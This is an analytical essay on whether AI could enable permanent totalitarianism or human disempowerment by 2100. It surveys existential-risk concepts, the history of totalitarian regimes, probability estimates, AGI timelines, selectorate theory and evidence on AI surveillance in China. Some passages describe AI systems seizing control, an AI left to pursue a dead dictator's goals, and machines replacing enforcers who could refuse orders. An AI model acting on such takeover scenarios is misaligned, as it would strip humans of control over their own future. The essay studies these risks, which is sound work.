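# Could AI bring totalitarianism or human disempowerment by 2100? Scenarios, indicators and probabilities

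## What is being forecast: a bad future that people survive

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about human extinction, but some also worry about a future in which people survive but have no say in it. In one version, a small group uses AI to rule everyone else, perhaps through a totalitarian state, which tries to control all of social life as well as politics. In the other, people lose control to AI systems, or to firms and governments that run on AI and no longer answer to anyone. This second version is usually called human disempowerment.

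A totalitarian state in 2100 might use software to read every message and track every person by their face. Machines would do the policing, so there would be no human officers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated factories would fund the state, so a strike would not hurt the rulers. People who wanted a different government would have no soldiers to win over and no way to meet others who agreed with them.

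In a world of the second kind, there is no tyrant, everyone is well fed and elections still happen, but human decisions make little difference. AI systems run the companies, draft the laws and manage the power grid, and they work faster than any person can follow. If parliament votes to shrink an industry, nothing changes, because the ministry that should act consists of AI systems that depend on that industry, and switching them off would stop the food deliveries.

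Both pictures are inventions, and people who know the field disagree sharply about how likely either is.

### Existential catastrophe and dystopia

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) ranks harms by how many people and generations they affect and how badly they affect them. An existential catastrophe is at the extreme of both scales because it affects all or nearly all future generations and causes death or a lasting collapse in the quality of life.

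So a future can be bad even if people survive it. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* lists death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence among the "terminal" harms to a single person. The prisoner may live for decades, but not the life he hoped for. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry accordingly gives permanent global totalitarianism, alongside extinction, as a standard example of an existential risk.

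Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. In permanent stagnation, humanity never reaches "technological maturity" (roughly, the most control over nature that anyone could achieve). In flawed realization, humanity reaches it, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. In subsequent ruination, things go well for a while and then go permanently wrong. A world dictatorship with very advanced AI would most naturally count as flawed realization. A dictatorship that froze technology to protect itself would count as stagnation, and Bostrom mentions a stable global regime of that kind.

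Human disempowerment is harder to classify. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, not the biological species, and he sees no reason to think that the species boundary determines what is worth caring about. On that view, one could argue that a flourishing civilization of AI systems, with humans as powerless dependants, has lost none of its potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, avoid this question by defining permanent human disempowerment as a separate endpoint, which humanity reaches when it has lost both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it. They add that this could happen while people stay alive and prosperous. Their definition is easier to forecast with because it does not require judging the worth of AI minds.

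Bostrom explains why permanence matters so much with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also ends the rest of human history. A dictatorship that lasts forever would also take away that future. The argument rests on adding up the value of lives across time, which Bostrom says he is assuming. Readers who reject that assumption can still object to living under rulers they cannot remove.

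The definition of existential catastrophe is imprecise. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to, and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. The choice matters especially for dictatorships. Suppose a world regime takes power in 2060 and has a one in five chance of ever falling. A good future is still possible, so on one reading humanity keeps its potential, even though most of the future's expected value is already lost. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about this regime but disagree about whether an existential catastrophe has happened.

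In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord calls the bad future that people survive an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization continues but is stuck in a terrible form. He lists it alongside extinction and a collapse of civilization without recovery. He then asks how many of the people living in it want it, and the EA Forum entry on dystopia gives the possible answers with examples.

A bad future may last even if almost nobody wants it. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but it lasts because they all comply, knowing that a lone rebel would be killed. Ord calls this an undesired dystopia. The example is deliberately absurd, but the same mechanism operates in overfishing and arms races, where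 each party does what is sensible for itself and all end up worse off.

In an enforced dystopia, a few people want the bad future and force it on everyone else. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard fictional example, and North Korea is arguably a real one, limited to one country.

A bad future could also be one that most people want. In Bostrom's example, people hand more and more over to digital copies of minds or to AI agents, until the world is busy, clever and productive but contains no conscious beings. Its inhabitants might insist that their lives are going splendidly. The example fits poorly here because it is doubtful that anyone has survived. A closer case of a desired dystopia would be a population so comfortable under AI management that it never asks for control back.

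Whether that last case is a dystopia depends on one's ethics. The EA Forum entry defines a dystopia as a civilization "devoid of most value", and notes that under classical utilitarianism this might include even a world where everyone forever enjoys the life of today's most privileged people, because so much more happiness was possible. A simpler definition works better for forecasting. It counts any very bad social order that people survive, permanent or not, because people with quite different moral theories can agree that the subjects of a police state live badly.

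### Who holds control, and whether anyone can take it back

Three terms from AI research come up often in this debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all such work. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people directing it intend. Good alignment protects against AI systems that seize control for themselves, but not against a dictator, who would want his systems to obey him.

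It therefore matters who is in charge as well as how bad things are. The table sorts futures by who controls important decisions and whether people could still undo the arrangement.

| Who holds control | People can still reverse it | Nobody can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Many people | Ordinary government, good or bad; voters can undo a foolish law | A society that most members want to keep, though it has lost most of what is worth having |
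| A few people | Dictatorship of the familiar kind; a coup with AI that later fails | Permanent totalitarianism, or other permanent rule by a small group that nobody can check |
| AI systems | A loss of control that people notice and repair | Permanent human disempowerment under AI rule |
| Nobody | Civil war; an arms race that a treaty could end | Permanent human disempowerment by drift, with competition setting the course; collapse without recovery |

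The second row of the table covers rule by a small group, and the third and fourth cover human disempowerment. Both are existential catastrophes in the right-hand column. Ordinary bad government is near the top left, and people can still end it, however much misery it causes. The table omits extinction because it leaves nobody to govern. AI systems that took control by force might kill everyone or let people live, so a takeover could lead either to extinction or to an outcome in the table.

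The boundaries between the rows are not sharp. A president who follows AI advice on every question still holds office, and it is not obvious when such a case moves from the second row to the third. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a workable test. They argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace the systems they rely on, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. By that test, a government that could dismiss its AI advisers next month and live with the results is still in charge.

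The columns are harder to judge than the rows. Someone living under an AI-equipped dictatorship in 2100 could say who rules, but could not know whether the regime would last another ten years or ten thousand. A forecast about 2100 might therefore settle who rules (the row), but how long that rule will last (the column) would remain a matter of argument.

### Why 2100

The choice of 2100 seems to come more from convention than from any argument. Writers on existential risk have long thought in centuries. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives its typical risk estimates for "this century" and considers natural disasters such as asteroid impacts over the next hundred years. Soon after 2000, those two periods were nearly the same, and both ended around 2100, a round number. Survey designers then needed a fixed date, and questions about what will happen "before 2100" are now common.

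2100 is still a reasonable end date. A child born in 2026 would be 74 then, so the question concerns people already alive. Most forecasters also expect AGI to have arrived by 2100, while an end date of 2040 would leave out much of the risk. But because the end date is fixed, the forecast period shrinks each year. An estimate for "this century" made in 2013 covered 87 years and one made now covers 74, so they are not quite estimates of the same thing.

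Current forecasts differ very widely on how many of those 74 years would have AGI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group under Daniel Kokotajlo, is among the forecasters who expect the fastest progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. AGI is a broader milestone, which the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group does not expect a long wait between such milestones, because the automated researchers would themselves speed up the work. If AGI came in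 2028, 72 years of the century would remain, and even if it came ten years after 2027, 63 would remain.

The group changed its mind because of a report by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that its progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, is now very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

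The forecast has also moved a great deal. In April, Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that replaces a company's software engineers was the middle of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Seven months later he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. Since the forecast moved that far in seven months, it could also move back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the method. He uses data from real research work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the length of task AI can reliably finish there grew much more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts imply. Naam and METR could both be right about what they measured, because their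 evidence concerns different companies and, as Naam says, Anthropic has not released comparable data.

The slow forecast comes from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters say 2047. The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives by 2100. With the 20 percent chance that it doesn't included, AGI becomes as likely as not by the late 2050s, which leaves a little over forty years in the century instead of fifty.

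Different definitions explain little of the disagreement. The panel's AGI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This takes less skill than matching the top experts at virtually everything. The AGI must also be for sale at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour, which might add some delay but hardly decades. A bigger difference is that the AI Futures Project assumes nobody slows development.

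The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, well before METR's report. It also forecast how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. Experts and superforecasters gave medians of about three and a half hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes, already close to the year-end forecast. This is a weak reason to lean somewhat earlier than 2050, because a panel could underrate progress on software tests and still be right that most other work is harder to automate.

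More years with AGI before 2100 give a small group more chances to seize power and allow more time for slow erosion, but they also give a bad regime longer to fall. Neither outcome strictly requires AGI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that more limited systems can already be hard to control once people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

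## Totalitarianism: what it is and why past cases ended

Most dictators mainly want political obedience, while totalitarian rulers also want to control how people work, worship and raise their children. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) attributes this difference to their aim of turning people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of the state. Hardly anyone changes that much voluntarily, so the rulers threatened harsh punishment and made the threats believable by carrying them out on a huge scale. By the estimates Caplan uses, the Nazis killed about 25 million civilians, the Soviet government 20 million and Mao Zedong's government in China 65 million. He thinks only a small part of this brutality was necessary to keep power.

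In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan argues that a future totalitarian regime could last far longer than past ones did. Whether history supports him depends partly on which regimes count as totalitarian.

### What makes a regime totalitarian

The Italian Fascists, who wanted nothing to exist outside the state, brought the word "totalitarianism" into politics in the 1920s and 1930s as a boast. Scholars later applied it to Nazi Germany and the communist countries. Brooker's *Non-Democratic Regimes* compares the scholars' theories.

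The philosopher Hannah Arendt, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), counted only two cases, Germany from 1938 to 1945 and the Soviet Union after 1929 together with the governments it set up in Eastern Europe. She thought they were new because they aimed to permanently dominate every individual in every part of life. As they pursued this goal, the secret police extended the terror from real opponents to people whom the ideology marked as enemies whatever they had done, such as Jews or members of a hostile class, and finally to victims picked at random.

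Other scholars preferred a checklist. According to Friedrich and Brzezinski (1965), in *The Totalitarian Syndrome*, a totalitarian dictatorship combines six traits:

1. an elaborate ideology that covers all of life and promises a perfected world;
2. a single mass party, typically led by one man;
3. a system of terror, physical or psychological, run by the party or the secret police;
4. near-complete control of mass communication;
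5. near-complete control of weapons;
6. central direction of the economy.

A state can have one or two of these traits without being totalitarian. Most modern governments, for example, control nearly all the heavy weapons in their territory. The list is also specific to its period. *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship* (Friedrich and Brzezinski, 1969) describes the system as autocracy adapted to twentieth-century industrial society. A ruler in 2100 might not need a mass party.

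The political scientist Juan Linz noticed that most dictatorships did not fit the description of totalitarianism. In *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, Linz and Stepan compare regimes on four points and add a "post-totalitarian" type for countries such as the Soviet Union after Stalin.

| | Totalitarian | Post-totalitarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent groups | Almost none; the party has destroyed the old ones | Some social and economic life outside the party, but no legal rival to it | Few in politics, often many in business, religion and society |
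| Ideology | Detailed, with a utopia to reach | Still official, but belief has faded | Loose attitudes without a guiding doctrine |
| Mobilization | Constant, with a demand for enthusiasm | Routine attendance and boredom | Little, except in brief periods |
| Leader | No defined limits; insiders are in danger too | Party procedures act as a check | Vague but fairly predictable limits |

Franco's Spain was Linz's original example of an authoritarian regime. In *Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*, Linz grants that the Falange, the Spanish fascist movement, had totalitarian ambitions, but he stresses that the regime contained a limited pluralism from the start. Under totalitarian rule, that pluralism disappears. In the classical definitions of totalitarianism, which Linz (2000) reviews in *Totalitarian Systems*, a dominant party destroys any boundary between state and society.

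One-party rule differs from totalitarianism because the term describes who governs, not how they govern. Brooker points out that a party dictatorship can be totalitarian or merely authoritarian. Few scholars called the African one-party states of the 1960s totalitarian.

Mass surveillance is also distinct from totalitarianism. A democracy that reads everyone's messages may do serious harm, but its citizens can still vote the government out and run their own churches, newspapers and unions. Surveillance can also grow as a regime becomes less totalitarian. Linz and Stepan observe that security services like the East German Stasi sometimes became more pervasive when the communist states of Eastern Europe gave up the worst Stalinist repression.

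The main criticism of the concept of totalitarianism is that no regime has ever achieved total control. Research on ordinary life under Hitler and Stalin found that their control over society, and especially over what people believed, was far from complete. For instance, local Nazi leaders could make townspeople attend meetings and feign enthusiasm, but both sides largely understood that it was an act. Many scholars therefore dropped the term. It is still usable if it refers to autocrats' attempt to control all social life, which can succeed to varying degrees.

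### North Korea, China and a mild world state

North Korea can reasonably be called a totalitarian state controlled by one family. It has an official ideology, a ruling party, prison camps and closed media. Linz and Stepan, however, group Kim Il Sung's regime with Marcos's Philippines and the Shah's Iran under "sultanism", in which one man rules by whim through relatives and cronies, and nobody takes the ideology seriously. The Kim dynasty fits this description well, but sultanistic rulers mobilize their people only occasionally, whereas Brooker singles out North Korea among the communist regimes that drove their populations toward economic targets even harder than the Soviet Union did.

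Present-day China is harder to classify. Caplan calls it authoritarian since Deng Xiaoping's reforms, but "post-totalitarian" seems closer. The Communist Party allows private business and a good deal of private life, but it keeps its ideology official and tolerates no rival. Under Xi Jinping, China has also moved partway back toward totalitarianism. In 2018 it abolished the limit on presidential terms, the sort of check on the leader that distinguishes post-totalitarian regimes from totalitarian ones. Still, most Chinese people can change jobs, start a company or ignore politics, which they could not do under Mao.

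A single world government that keeps everyone fed, kills nobody and is impossible to remove could be totalitarian or not, depending on how it treats people. If its officials collect taxes, prevent wars and otherwise leave people alone, power is extremely concentrated but the government is not totalitarian. If they use drugs or genetic engineering to make everyone docile, it is totalitarian even though nobody is afraid. Caplan raises this possibility and compares it to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people want to do what their government asks.

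Such a state would lack the terror on Friedrich and Brzezinski's list, but terror was only a means. They thought police terror might decline once a generation had grown up fully indoctrinated, and a later theorist, Leonard Schapiro, left the secret police off his list of the regime's main instruments. How long a regime lasts doesn't determine whether it is totalitarian either, since a totalitarian regime may fall within four years and a gentle one may last forever.

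### Why the past regimes ended

| Regime | In power | Length | How totalitarian rule ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | 12 years | Military defeat |
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | 74 years | Terror eased after Stalin's death in 1953; the party lost power in 1991 |
| Maoist China | 1949–1976 | 27 years | Reform after Mao's death; the party still rules |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 1975–1979 | About 4 years | Military defeat |
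| North Korea | Since 1948 | 78 years so far | It has not ended |

How long Soviet totalitarianism lasted depends on which years count as totalitarian. Communist rule lasted 74 years, but Stalin died about 35 years into it. Arendt dates the start of totalitarianism to 1929, so if it ended with his death, it lasted about 24 years.

The main totalitarian regimes did not last, and in a summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether their short lives were "inherent or accidental". If such states break down by their nature, the danger is self-limiting, but if they were merely unlucky, future rulers could learn from their mistakes and stay in power indefinitely. He thinks most of the evidence points to bad luck.

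Nazi rule ended because Germany lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan sees every reason to think he would have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy, as his own generals wanted. But the regime's concentration of power may have made defeat more likely. Caplan also describes how such power lets one man's quirks decide the fate of millions, and how officials hide bad news because reporting it looks disloyal. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and Hitler declared war on the United States. Rulers who make such large blunders will tend to lose wars if they face an enemy strong enough to beat them.

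In the Soviet Union and China, totalitarianism ended through changes of leader. Nikita Khrushchev, who succeeded Stalin after a power struggle, killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let the party learn that Stalin had been a tyrant. The colleagues who later removed Khrushchev silenced discussion of Stalin's tyranny but did not bring back mass murder. As they aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find, and in 1985 they chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his own moderate reforms. The Eastern European governments fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union two years later. China changed faster. After Mao's death in 1976 and a brief power struggle, Deng Xiaoping privatized farming in all but name and made Maoist ideology much less important in daily life.

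Caplan argues that the communist regimes ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them, although they could have carried on. He rejects the explanation that communism simply did not work, because the regimes were most secure when they performed worst. Stalin and Mao were safe while millions of their subjects starved, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. The Politburo could have avoided the Soviet collapse by considering only hardliners as leaders, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

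The problem is harder to fix than this suggests. Linz and Stepan argue that heirs would soften almost any such regime, because senior officials under a totalitarian leader are in as much danger as everyone else. Of the nine members of Stalin's Politburo in 1930, five were dead or missing by 1937. When the leader dies, the surviving officials badly want to limit what the next one can do to them.

Caplan later gave another reason in an exchange with his readers, Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*. He argued that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to the top, but an established regime attracts cautious opportunists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. If he is right, softening is nearly inherent in any totalitarian regime whose leaders die. His case that totalitarianism could last then rests mostly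 on new technology, because better planning by the old rulers would not have been enough to prevent softening.

The existence of freer countries also weakened these regimes. Party officials were the people most likely to see the outside world, and they could tell it was richer and happier, so doubts spread at the very top. Linz and Stepan think the East German and Czechoslovak regimes fell so quickly in 1989 partly because middle-ranking officials were no longer sure they had the right to shoot protesters.

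A ruler can close the borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But a closed country cannot borrow ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove the government at little risk to themselves. Opening up, however, exposes the regime's future leaders to demoralizing comparisons with other countries. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

Caplan acknowledges that the historical sample is tiny, and he treats the linked collapses across the Soviet bloc as essentially one data point.

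### Does North Korea count against the argument?

North Korea has outlasted the Soviet Union. Power passed from Kim Il Sung to his son in 1994 and to his grandson in 2011, and neither heir dismantled the system, even though South Korea, a rich democracy, lies across the border.

North Korea's survival counts against the claim that succession and comparison with freer countries wear totalitarian regimes down. But it supports Caplan's larger thesis, because it suggests that the other regimes could have lasted longer. He expected isolation to keep a regime in power for a few generations, and the Kims are now in their third. He also predicted that freer neighbours would overwhelm such a state in the long run. That looks less likely now that North Korea has nuclear weapons, because nobody could remove its government at little risk.

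Heredity may be part of the explanation. One of Caplan's readers suggested on Bet On It that a ruling family can pick and train an equally brutal heir, whereas a dictator who fights his way to the top has already eliminated everyone as ruthless as himself. Another replied that a family offers few candidates and that sons don't always inherit their fathers' brutality. Caplan mostly agreed with the second reader. He thinks hereditary dictators are the most likely to give up power peacefully because they did not have to fight for it. Two Kims have inherited power and neither has given it up, but two successions in one family are weak evidence for a general rule.

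A forecast should include North Korea, even though calling it sultanistic and leaving it out of the sample would protect the theory. A family that controlled all of social life for centuries would be exactly the danger in question.

### How a future regime might last

Caplan doubts that surveillance, the technology people usually worry about, would have added much to the lifespan of past regimes. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. The real threat to the regime was that a secret sceptic inside the party might one day lead it. Caplan therefore worries about anything that would solve the problem of succession. Brain scans might expose doubters before they were promoted. Genetic testing might keep independent-minded people out of the party, or the state might breed loyal citizens. Life extension would be the simplest solution,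 because a leader who never died would need no successor. With it, he thinks, Stalin and Mao might still be in power.

These are guesses about machines that mostly do not exist, and earlier guesses went wrong. Orwell imagined that technology would help the police, but photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain organize and learn about the West. Caplan concedes this about the past and says the effect of future technology is hard to predict, but he still expects it to provide the missing ingredients eventually.

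He sees world government as the political danger. A global totalitarian state would have no richer neighbour to demoralize its officials and no enemy to conquer it. It could stagnate without endangering its survival, and stagnation might even help, because banning all change is easier than banning only dangerous changes. A few totalitarian states that shared the world, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as stable, since none would make the others look bad.

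Caplan expects world government to come slowly and by consent, if it comes at all. His example is the European Union, whose members gave up a surprising amount of sovereignty without being conquered. He fears that exaggerated alarm about other catastrophes would speed this up. Governments might unite against climate change, for example, and build institutions that a later tyrant takes over. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically but would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian, and by then no free countries would be left outside it.

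Bostrom also suggested a faster route, in which one country makes a breakthrough in something like AI and subjugates the rest. In 2008, Caplan thought this highly implausible because modern communications would break the leading country's monopoly before it could use it, and his estimates give this route little weight.

### Two estimates

Caplan gives a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He also gives four estimates that depend on how the world develops.

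| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing further is known | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

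World government matters most to these estimates. A world totalitarian state more or less requires the number of countries to fall to one, so the 5 percent overall risk and the 25 percent risk if there is only one country together imply about a one in five chance of a single world state within the millennium. Readers who think one in five is much too high or too low can adjust the 5 percent in proportion.

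None of these numbers is a forecast for 2100. If the 5 percent risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, the risk for the 74 years left in this century would be a little under 0.4 percent. Caplan would presumably put it lower, because he expected world government to take a few centuries. He called the exercise guesswork and wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

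A second estimate comes from *Risks of stable totalitarianism* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on which problems to work on. It divides the danger into three steps: a totalitarian regime has to arise, dominate all or a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely.

80,000 Hours regards the first step as likely. About half of all countries are autocracies, and in a fifth of them citizens cannot vote for their leaders or legislature at all. Dominating the world is much harder. The British Empire at its peak held about a quarter of the world's land and people, the Mongols held less land, and large-scale conquest has been rare for fifty years. A regime might achieve domination through a decisive lead in AI, or by capturing a great power or a future world government. It would then have to overcome the three forces that 80,000 Hours says ended earlier regimes,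 which are outside competition, internal resistance and succession. 80,000 Hours adds that a dictator could address succession by leaving an AI system in charge, with instructions to pursue his goals after his death, a possibility Caplan's chapter does not mention.

80,000 Hours divides the question slightly differently in its estimate for roughly the next century. It gives a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.3 percent. It rates the chance of success so low because a dictator seeking permanent rule would have to solve hard technical problems, defeat fierce resistance and anticipate every later change that could weaken his control. It also expects the rest of the world to fight back because the outcome would be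 so terrible.

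## Whether AI would let rulers do without people's cooperation

Resistance can bring a ruler down because he cannot govern alone. He needs soldiers to fight, police to make arrests and officials to run the ministries, and any of them can refuse. Several writers now argue that AI could end this dependence. Their argument has five steps:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders.
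2. Those people can refuse, and a ruler loses power if enough of them refuse at once.
3. AI and robots could do their work.
4. The machines would carry out whatever the ruler ordered.
5. So a ruler with enough machines could ignore people's refusal.

Writers often leave out the fourth step, but the argument fails without it, because a ruler gains little by replacing soldiers who might disobey with machines that might also disobey.

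AI would remove the safeguard of people refusing to carry out orders, but that safeguard has never protected everyone. Enough people obeyed Hitler, Stalin and Mao for their regimes to kill tens of millions of civilians. Refusal works best when a ruler orders his men to attack people they see as their own, as in East Germany in 1989, when officials lost confidence in their right to shoot protesters. It gives a despised minority much less protection.

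### Hume's guards and the winning coalition

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, an essay from the 1740s, the philosopher David Hume wondered why the many submit so easily to the few. He reasoned that because the governed are always stronger than their governors, rulers have nothing to support them except opinion. He thought this was true even of military dictators. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion".

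Hume argued that a tyrant could not rule by fear alone. His own physical strength reaches only a short way, so he can frighten a whole country only if people believe that others will obey him. Machines that answered directly to him could remove that physical limit.

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), formalizes Hume's point. The "selectorate" is everyone with some say in who rules, and the "winning coalition" is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. Its members stay loyal as long as he gives them more than they could expect from a rival. A rival can promise them large rewards, but they can't rely on that promise because he may not need them once he has won.

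Suppose a state has an income of $10 billion a year and a selectorate of 1 million people, and the ruler needs 100,000 of them as officers, police and officials. A rival who shared the whole income among 100,000 supporters could offer each of them $100,000. But a defector has only a one in ten chance of being one of them, so the offer is worth $10,000 to him. The ruler has to pay each supporter slightly more than that, which comes to about $1 billion and leaves the ruler $9 billion.

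If machines do most of the work and the ruler needs only 1,000 people, the rival can offer $10 million each. But a defector's chance of a place falls to one in a thousand, so the offer is still worth $10,000 on average. The ruler can match that for all 1,000 supporters with $10 million, instead of $1 billion. In general, if the income is R, the selectorate has S people and the coalition has W, a defector can expect R/S and the ruler pays W × R/S.

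A smaller coalition also changes how the ruler spends money. Roads and courts are a cheap way to please 100,000 supporters, because all of them benefit at once, but a ruler who needs only 1,000 can pay them directly. According to the theory, ordinary people would get worse government as the coalition shrank, even if nobody wished them harm.

The model is crude. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of a ruling elite often have power through their own seniority or skill, and do not lose everything when the ruler falls. Her objection matters a good deal if the remaining 1,000 people are the engineers who run the machines.

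### Amodei's and Ball's versions

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that today's autocrats can be only as repressive as their enforcers allow, because they need people to carry out their orders and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He argues that an autocracy with powerful AI would not have those limits. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time and runs as millions of copies.

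He worries about four uses of such a system. Swarms of armed drones might defeat any army and follow every citizen. Surveillance software might read all electronic communication and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. AI companions that had known people for years might talk them into an ideology. An AI strategist might advise the ruler how to combine the other three.

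Amodei lists the Chinese Communist Party first among possible culprits, followed by democracies with strong AI, and he also lists AI companies, including his own. Democracies have rules that stop armies and intelligence services from turning on their own citizens, but tools that need very few operators could get around those rules. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" could let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's help. He raised this again in March 2026, contrasting drones with soldiers, who can question an unlawful command (Business Today, 2026).

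Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject. When the essay came out, Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, have accused the company of spreading fear to influence regulation. The accusation is a reason to want evidence from people who do not sell AI, though it does not refute the argument. Amodei says he does not mean to convey certainty "or even likelihood".

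Dean Ball, who leads the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, published a similar argument in a personal capacity in September 2026. He describes the modern state as the result of a long bargain in which rulers needed soldiers, police, a huge bureaucracy and willing taxpayers, and had to offer something in return. If machines supplied the force and did the paperwork, rulers might no longer need the bargain. Ball quotes Hume's remark about opinion and doubts that it will stay true.

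Amodei mostly fears that someone will use AI to seize or keep power. Ball sees a danger even without such a person, because rulers could lose their main reason to respect elections and the constitution while both remained in place. Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his response to Amodei's essay. He worries less that AI favours autocracy than that the foundations of democracy stop working once the state no longer needs many people's willing cooperation.

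Both essays are mainly about AI systems that do not exist yet. The best evidence on what AI already does for rulers concerns surveillance.

### Surveillance

Chinese police were already buying facial recognition on a large scale in the 2010s. In 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province signed a contract requiring a system that covered at least 30 million people. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected this and other contracts for *AI-tocracy* to find out whether officials buy the technology in response to unrest, and whether it works.

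They combined 9,267 reported episodes of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with data on nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as to boycott something.

Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after an episode of unrest. The unrest may not have caused the purchases, since a booming city might have both more protests and a bigger police budget. The researchers therefore looked at unrest driven by the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. The results were similar, so the purchases were probably a response to the unrest.

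The weather also made it possible to test whether the technology works. Conditions that usually bring people onto the streets led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This makes it less likely that the places with more police facial recognition were calmer simply because they were richer or more modern.

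Police departments that bought more AI went on to hire fewer people and shifted towards skilled desk work. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that machines can do enforcers' work, the third step of the argument. But the departments kept hiring, and they still needed people to make arrests.

Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their count of unrest also comes from news reports, so censorship could make places look calmer than they were. They think this is unlikely to matter much, because the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest. A bigger limitation for a forecast is that the data end in 2020, before language models could read messages in bulk, so they cannot show how well current systems work.

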